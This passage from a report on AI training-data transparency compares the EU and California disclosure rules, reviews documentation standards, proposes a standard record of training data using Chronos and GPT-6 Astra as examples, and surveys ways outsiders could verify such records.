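The dates are more useful. OpenAI's crawling ended in about May 2026, and it collected some data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model's release on 3 September. OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of April 2026. A tester who relied on that cutoff could use questions about May or June events that were covered in the training data, and *FinCutBench* found that the model's knowledge extended to about June. The August date is safer for choosing test data, but OpenAI refers to "some data collected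 no later than 6 August 2026", which, read literally, sets no limit on the rest.

OpenAI describes its most important scraped sites only by type, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites. This does not appear to meet the requirement, because the template gives "example.com" as a sample entry and suggests attaching the list as a file. In its defence, OpenAI could cite the Commission's notice, which allows a "summarised narrative form".

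The list of large public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but names only one large one, Common Crawl, for text. If no public image dataset exceeded the 3% threshold, there must have been at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each make only 99%. The same is true of audio and of video. OpenAI may well have used that many small datasets of each kind, but it does not say so in the summary. It also does not identify which of Common Crawl's many snapshots it used, so an outsider cannot search the right one for test questions.

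### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. Besides those in the table at the start of this section, they include the purpose of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

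An earlier draft of the California law required an entry for each dataset, including its number of data points, according to the Assembly committee that analysed the bill in 2024. Readers could have used those entries to calculate each dataset's share of the corpus. The final law requires only a summary of all the datasets, and the number of data points can be given as a range.

The law also does not define a data point. The greenhouse day could be one data point (a recording), three (its variates), 24 (its time steps) or 72 (its values), and a developer could defend any of these. It is also unclear whether the law covers forecasting models. It defines generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content, such as text or images, that resembles its training data. A model that generates possible future paths for a series might fit that definition, but the law's examples suggest legislators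 had other systems in mind.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems together. Comparing it with the EU summary shows an inconsistency.

| | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | California statement |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Top band for each of four kinds of data | "Trillions of tokens" for all kinds together |
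| Start of collection | About March 2013 | About 2018 |
| End of collection | May 2026 for crawling, August 2026 overall | Still continuing |
| First use | Not required | 2021 |
| Large datasets named | Common Crawl | None |

OpenAI did not exist in March 2013. The EU date is in a section that excludes datasets compiled by others, such as Common Crawl, so it should refer to pages that OpenAI or a contractor collected. It may be the date of the oldest pages rather than the date they were collected. The date of first use is also puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, though the company may have counted only the systems that the law covers. Both documents could be accurate under some interpretation, but readers cannot tell which one is correct.

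Other developers' statements also give few specifics. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists public, licensed and proprietary datasets as sources but names none of them. xAI's statement describes broad groups of data, according to Popular AI. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the style of Anthropic's statement that the company had an AI write it. That may indicate how seriously Anthropic took the task, but it doesn't show that the contents are wrong. The law firm Goodwin predicts in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that other companies will model their statements on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do, vague answers could become the norm.

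### xAI's challenge in court

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition. According to Popular AI, xAI has sued to stop the state from enforcing it. The company argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the required summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

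On 4 March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and no court has issued a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

The trade-secret argument is weak for corpus size, since a developer can give a range. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because two careful companies could count the same data and publish numbers that differ by a factor of 72. Defining "data point" would resolve that complaint and make the disclosures more useful.

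Other legislation deals with narrower questions. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting their personal data. California's *Assembly Bill No. 412*, introduced in February 2025, concerned copyrighted material in training data.

### Datasheets, model cards and machine-readable metadata

Researchers had proposed voluntary standards years before these laws. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A datasheet answers questions such as how many instances the dataset contains, what each instance represents, whether any are redundant, and how the compilers recommend splitting the data for training and testing. It also covers when the compilers collected the data and whether the data dates from the same period. The EU template doesn't make this distinction, which matters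 for time series.

The word "instance" in datasheets is ambiguous for time series. A compiler could apply it to a recording, a channel or a window, so InsectWingbeat could have 50,000 instances or 10 million. Datasheets also have no standard questions about a series' sampling frequency or number of variates. Each datasheet describes only one dataset, so even perfect datasheets for all 132 real datasets in the mixture used by Wen and colleagues would not show how often the training program drew on each.

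Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper, give a model's version, date, intended uses and test results, and describe the data used to train and test it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to reveal much about proprietary training data, and ask for a basic description in that case. The format has no standard field for overlap between training and test data. It also leaves much of the detail to the developer. The card for TimesFM-3, for example, gives cutoffs for two of its four sources.

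Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, makes such descriptions readable by programs. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, licence, version and publication date, and describes the fields in each record so that software can load them. It can also include a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Matching checksums would identify duplicate files in a corpus, but not rescaled copies like that of the Australian electricity data, because changing a single digit changes the checksum. Croissant can record the period a dataset covers, but it has no required fields for sampling frequency, number of variates or the source series of a summarised copy.

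### The Open Source Initiative's data requirement

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Developers who want to use the label must provide enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe all the data, including any they cannot share, and explain where it came from and how they selected and processed it. They must also list the datasets that are public or available from third parties and say how to obtain them.

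The definition requires much more detail about the data's composition than either law. It does not require developers to release the data itself, a choice that some advocates of open software opposed. The developer of a forecasting model would presumably have to publish the sampling weights and the programs that generate synthetic series, since nobody could build an equivalent system without them. But the definition does not list these items, set any units or require an overlap check.

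Private data makes the test hard to apply. Given a detailed description of Datadog's monitoring records, another company with similar records might be able to train a model comparable to Toto, but a university without such records could not, however skilled its researchers.

### Three fallacies of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws of this kind rest on three fallacies and describes each as a gap.

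The specification gap is the difference between the purpose of a law and the information it requires. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel needs to know whether the book was in the corpus. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and distinguish it from descriptions of the data, samples, and access to the whole dataset. AB 2013 and the EU summary provide descriptions. People who test models face the same gap, because they can't tell from a description such as "general web content" whether the corpus contains a particular test question.

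Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because companies must disclose more than anyone can check. Shen and colleagues consider it extremely hard to verify a description of training data by examining the finished model. They compare this with nutrition labels in the United States, which also have enforcement problems, although a laboratory can at least analyse the food.

The impact gap is that disclosing information may not change anything. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws produce, and that companies can comply without changing their practices. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not explain why a developer chose them. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how they choose which pages their crawlers collect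 first.

A disclosure can be useful even if only a few specialists read it. Testers can already use the August date for GPT-6 Astra, and anyone can ask OpenAI to explain why its two collection dates are five years apart. Enforcement powers also seem to have had an effect. The number of summaries that the Dublin researchers could assess rose from five in January to 39 when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. Some of the increase reflects new models, but companies that had published nothing for months released summaries in the final weeks. They have not yet named the websites they scrape, so the AI Office's response to that omission will better test whether enforcement can improve the content of summaries as well as increase their number.

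More detailed descriptions of training data would help people comparing models more than copyright holders. A description could give exact sizes, defined units and the date of the latest data, and a developer can publish overlap statistics without releasing any data. But an illustrator who wants to know whether a company used one of her drawings would still need a way to look it up.

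## What a complete report of training data would contain

An evaluator may have to read the paper, its appendix and sometimes the source code to find out what data a forecasting model was trained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, note that doing this for a dozen models takes a great deal of work, and that peer reviewers have missed overlaps. A standard record would put the facts in one place. The table below lists its fields and who proposed each one. "Added here" means the field, or part of it, follows from the mismatches in earlier sections rather than from a published proposal.

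| Field | What the developer would enter | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every checkpoint, each with its release date | Mitchell and colleagues (version and date); one date per checkpoint added here |
| Inherited facts | Which statements about an earlier model still apply | Islam and Zaman |
| Size | Time steps and values; for text, bytes and tokens, with the tokenizer named | Wan and colleagues (size); the paired units added here |
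| Series | Number before splitting by channel, after splitting, and after removing duplicates | Added here |
| Sources | Each dataset with its size, version and licence | Open Source Initiative (full list); AI Accountability Lab (version); size and licence for each added here |
| Origin | Shares of recorded, simulated, blended and synthetic data | Added here |
| Use in training | Sampling weight of each source and number of passes | Added here |
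| Dates | Latest data in each source | Meyer and colleagues (latest date overall); one date per source added here |
| Overlap | Tests checked, matching rule and share found | Zhang, Klyman and colleagues; Wan and colleagues |
| Access | Who can inspect or search the data | Wan and colleagues |

The field for inherited facts would save developers from repeating information they have already documented. Islam and Zaman recommend a concise record that links each aspect of pre-training to either current or earlier documentation. At present, missing documentation is hard to interpret. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found an EU summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether one model was the base for the other.

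Some developers already publish much of this. The page for Forgis' *hepa-corpus*, an open collection of time series, gives its size as 567,637 records, 4.58 billion "channel-timesteps" (single values) and 13.8 gigabytes. It also gives the licence for each source and lists the sources that Forgis left out because it could not clear them for redistribution.

### A record for Chronos

Ansari and colleagues published enough to fill most of the fields for the original Chronos models, although readers have to calculate several entries from their tables.

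| Field | Entry for Chronos |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Four sizes of the main model and one variant |
| Inherited facts | None, as this was the first release |
| Size of recorded data | 84.2 billion values, or about 2.0 billion time steps |
| Recorded series | About 185,000 before splitting, 893,208 after, and 434,000 without coarser copies |
| Sources | 28 named datasets, with no version numbers |
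| Origin of training examples | 30% excerpts from one recorded series, 60% blends of two or three, 10% synthetic |
| Use in training | Equal weight for each dataset in making blends; 4.6 passes over the blends and 5.1 over the synthetic series |
| Dates | Years for 16 of the 28 datasets, none later than 2022 |
| Overlap | 27 test datasets left out of training; the end of each series held back in 15 others |
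| Access | Public download |

The time-step figure depends on how the weather data is stored. About 98% of the recorded values come from WeatherBench, which covers a global grid of 2,048 cells from 1979 to 2018. The corpus has hourly, daily and weekly versions, each with 225,280 series, or 110 per cell. LOTSA, Moirai's corpus, stores all the quantities for a cell as one multivariate series. Storing WeatherBench the same way would remove most of the 84 billion time steps from the count.

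The released files show similar splitting in smaller datasets. An Australian dataset of temperature and rain has 422 rows on Hugging Face and 32,072 series in the paper, or 76 series per row. The New York ride-hailing data has 156 rows and 2,340 series. The estimates for time steps and series before splitting also include these groupings.

The sampling weights change the description of the corpus even more. To make a blend, the published procedure picks one of the 28 datasets with equal probability and then takes a series from it. The mix of subjects in the sampled series is therefore very different from the mix in the corpus.

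| Subject | Share of recorded values | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and air quality | 98.6% | 25% |
| Energy | 1.0% | 32% |
| Web page views | 0.3% | 4% |
| Transport | 0.1% | 25% |
| Mixed series from the M4 forecasting competition | Under 0.1% | 14% |

A dataset of Brazilian city temperatures has only 12 series, but it is sampled as often as the hourly WeatherBench data. Making 10 million blends takes about 20 million excerpts, so each Brazilian series would supply about 60,000 and each hourly WeatherBench series about three. The real shares may differ somewhat, because excerpts must be 128 to 2,048 time steps long and many M4 series are shorter than that.

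The weakest entries concern dates, versions and overlap. The paper gives no years for 12 datasets. The blended files don't show them either, because their timestamps are dummy values, according to AutoGluon, the Amazon software project that hosts the data. Licences also vary by dataset, so readers have to look up each one.

Errors in one of the test datasets show why versions matter. The paper's table lists Dominick, a dataset of retail profits, as daily, but the description lists it as weekly. A maintainer later proposed a correction to the hosted copy (shchuro, in *Fix the timestamp frequency for the Dominick dataset*). Teams that downloaded Dominick at different times could therefore have different timestamps.

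To avoid overlap, Ansari and colleagues used different datasets for training and for the zero-shot tests, but information could still leak indirectly. One test uses readings from Australian weather stations, and the training data includes WeatherBench, which covers the whole world. A complete entry would report whether the team had checked for related series from the same dates.

### A record for GPT-6 Astra

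For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the entries below come from the summaries that the company published under EU and California law.

| Field | Entry for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Models covered | GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September 2026 |
| Inherited facts | Unclear; the California statement covers all of OpenAI's systems together |
| Size | Over 10 trillion text tokens, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video |
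| Sources | Common Crawl, with no snapshot named; types of website |
| Origin | Includes synthetic data; no share |
| Use in training | Neither law requires it |
| Dates | Crawling until about May 2026; some data as late as 6 August |
| Overlap | Neither law requires it |
| Access | Neither law requires it |

The entry on synthetic data comes from a sentence that Shen and colleagues quote from the California statement. The sentence is about OpenAI's systems in general, so even the "yes" for this model is an inference.

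The record is still more useful than a cell marked "undisclosed", because testers can use the August date to choose newer questions. A partial record is also more useful for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the model's release, lists its training data as undisclosed. But Anthropic reports in the system card, a document published with the model, that the data included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company also names its crawler and mentions removing duplicates. These details do not include the size of the data.

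Fable 5 also shows why a single release date can mislead. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). Someone who knew only the launch date might wonder why a study from late June left out the model.

### How the Chronos row changes

The record corrects or completes every entry for Chronos in the data rows of the MOMENT table and adds two new ones.

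| | MOMENT table | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Total observations | 84B | 84B recorded values, or about 2B time steps |
| Number of time series | 11M | 0.9M recorded and 11M generated |
| Public | yes | yes, with a separate licence for each dataset |
| Public release | March 2024 | Preprint March 2024, datasets June 2024 |
| Data drawn in training | – | At most 29.5B values |
| Latest data | – | 2022, among sources with dates |

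The June date comes from the upload history of AutoGluon's *chronos_datasets*.

Moirai's corpus is larger than that of Chronos when both are counted in the same unit. It is 2.7 times as large in values, and about 14 times as large in time steps if weather data is stored the same way in both. The MOMENT table gives Chronos three times as much data as Moirai because it counts Chronos in values and Moirai in time steps.

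### What developers can report without releasing data

A developer with private data could still fill in most of the record. It can give size as a range, though a narrower one than in the EU template. Maynard, who collects the EU summaries in a public dataset, compared 11 models and found six in the top band for text and five in the middle one. Narrower bands would still hide the exact figure. Fourteen bands, each with an upper limit twice its lower limit, would cover everything from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

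A developer could report composition as aggregate shares, such as 30% of training examples coming from licensed news, without naming a publisher. Each share needs a stated denominator because the choice can change the figure substantially. Weather, for example, makes up 99% of the Chronos data by values but 25% by draws. Rounding to the nearest 5% would help conceal the size of individual contracts.

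Developers can also run overlap checks themselves and publish the results. A useful entry would give the name and version of the test, the rule for a match, the share of test items with a match, and the model's score with and without those items. For time series, the program should first rescale each stretch of data:

z_t = (x_t − mean) / standard deviation

Two copies that differ only by a factor of 1,000, like the Australian electricity datasets, then become identical. The program would also need to sum hourly values by day and by week to catch copies at other frequencies. It could still miss copies with gaps filled differently, unless the rule allowed small differences.

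Finally, a developer can let an outsider inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement. This has a precedent in litigation, where a US court allowed authors suing OpenAI to inspect its training data for their work. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches only for exact passages would miss paraphrases and translations. The agreement should therefore cover the search method as well as access to the files.

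### How outsiders could check the record

The available methods check different parts of a record, and none of them covers all of it.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | A file is the same as when the developer published the hash | Whether the developer trained on it | Very little computation |
| Search of an open corpus | A passage is in the corpus | Reworded copies | Storing and running an index |
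| Third-party audit | The record matches the data and logs the auditor saw | Anything the developer withheld | Expert time for every release |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Training used only the data the developer had committed to | Where that data came from | Heavy extra computation |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, like the checksums in Croissant. A developer could hash every document, join the codes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one code remained. Publishing that last code would commit the developer to the whole collection without revealing it. The developer could later prove that a document was included by supplying the document and one code from each level of pairing, or about 30 codes for a collection of a billion documents.

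Hashes match only exact copies, so Shen and colleagues think cryptographic methods may work mainly for information with one exact form, such as metadata and training timestamps. Those methods would still cover the dates and version numbers in a record.

**Search tools.** Islam and Zaman point to Data Portraits, a tool for checking whether a text is in a corpus. Tools of this kind can store a compact index instead of the text itself. One common design, the Bloom filter, sets k positions in a table of m bits for each of n stored passages. It never misses an exact passage that is in the index, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, with a probability of about

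(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per passage and k = 7, this is about 0.8%. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 50 tokens, would need an index of about 250 gigabytes, which is small enough for a university to host. A developer could offer searches without releasing the corpus, but outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete.

A deeper problem with exact matching is that a developer could pass an exact search while still using a document's content. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages word for word after training on data that contained none of the passages' original word sequences. The models had pieced the passages together from fragments. A match in a model's output is therefore also slightly weaker evidence of training on a document than it appears.

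**Audits.** An auditor can check things that no test of the finished model would reveal, such as sampling weights, licences and the number of passes. But audits are hard to sustain. Shen and colleagues describe how US regulators sampled food products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later gave up random sampling. AI auditors would also face the problem that a new model can replace the one they have just examined.

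**Cryptographic proofs.** The developer first commits to a dataset, for example with the hashes described above. For each training step, the developer then proves that the calculation used only data from that set and that the model's parameters changed accordingly. Others can check the proof without seeing the data. Alternatively, the developer can train inside secure hardware that certifies which program ran on which data, but this requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. Shen and colleagues discuss both as research directions and list faster cryptography as a separate goal, so neither is yet a routine option for large models.

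Even a perfect proof would not show that the developer had described the data correctly, because a dataset labelled "licensed news" could still contain pirated books. For most fields, an audit that includes the training code and logs is the most practical check. Published hashes would make it harder to change the data afterwards.

Data owners can also test whether a model trained on their pages by placing a canary (a unique string, like those in some benchmarks) in them. If the model gives the canary a higher probability than 999 other strings made the same way, the odds of that happening by chance are one in 1,000. Like other membership tests, this one requires access to the model's probabilities, and it fails if the developer has filtered the canary out.

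### Short records and long ones

A full record of 28 datasets could run to hundreds of entries, and more information does not always help readers. Shen and colleagues cite US federal home loans, where borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms and struggle to understand the risks. Disclosure can also encourage vague warnings. After a rule on sesame labelling, more food products listed sesame, because companies ran little risk by over-reporting it. In its California statement, Google similarly writes that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. The statement covers all the company's generative AI services, so readers cannot tell which of them this applies to.

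The EU template is long, and developers often fill it in poorly. By 2 December 2026, AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, giving 27 a D+ or lower for usefulness. It also listed 46 models for which it could find no summary. Four of these are IBM Granite models, even though IBM has the highest score in the transparency index.

Vague questions are probably a bigger cause of poor answers than the length of the form. California requires less detail than the EU, and OpenAI's five-paragraph statement is vaguer than its EU summary. A short form works only if its questions are precise. A developer can easily answer "describe your data" without revealing anything, which is harder to do when asked for the latest date in each source.

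Some evidence suggests that specialists use documentation. Because other teams had named their sources, the TiRex and Toto teams were able to notice that solar data was connected to a benchmark and leave it out. Maynard and the Dublin researchers turn company documents into tables that others can compare. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries, including journalists and academics, instead of expecting ordinary users to read them. These examples do not show how often people consult training records, or whether they would use shorter records more.

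Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any existing data and making benchmark designers responsible for preventing leakage by testing only on later data. The training data record could then be very short, because designers would need only the date of each developer's latest training data. This approach would make rankings fairer, but it would not help determine whether a model's advantage came from its architecture or its data.

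The best compromise is a short summary on the model's page, with the full table of sources in a separate file that programs can read. The summary should cover size with its unit, the largest sources, the share of generated data, the latest date, overlap with tests, and changes since the last release. For Chronos, it could read:

> The training data contains 84 billion recorded values, 98% of them from WeatherBench. Of the training examples, 30% are recorded excerpts, 60% are blends, and 10% are synthetic. The latest dated source is from 2022, and 12 sources are undated. For the zero-shot tests, 27 datasets were excluded from the training data by name, but it may still contain related series. This is the first release.
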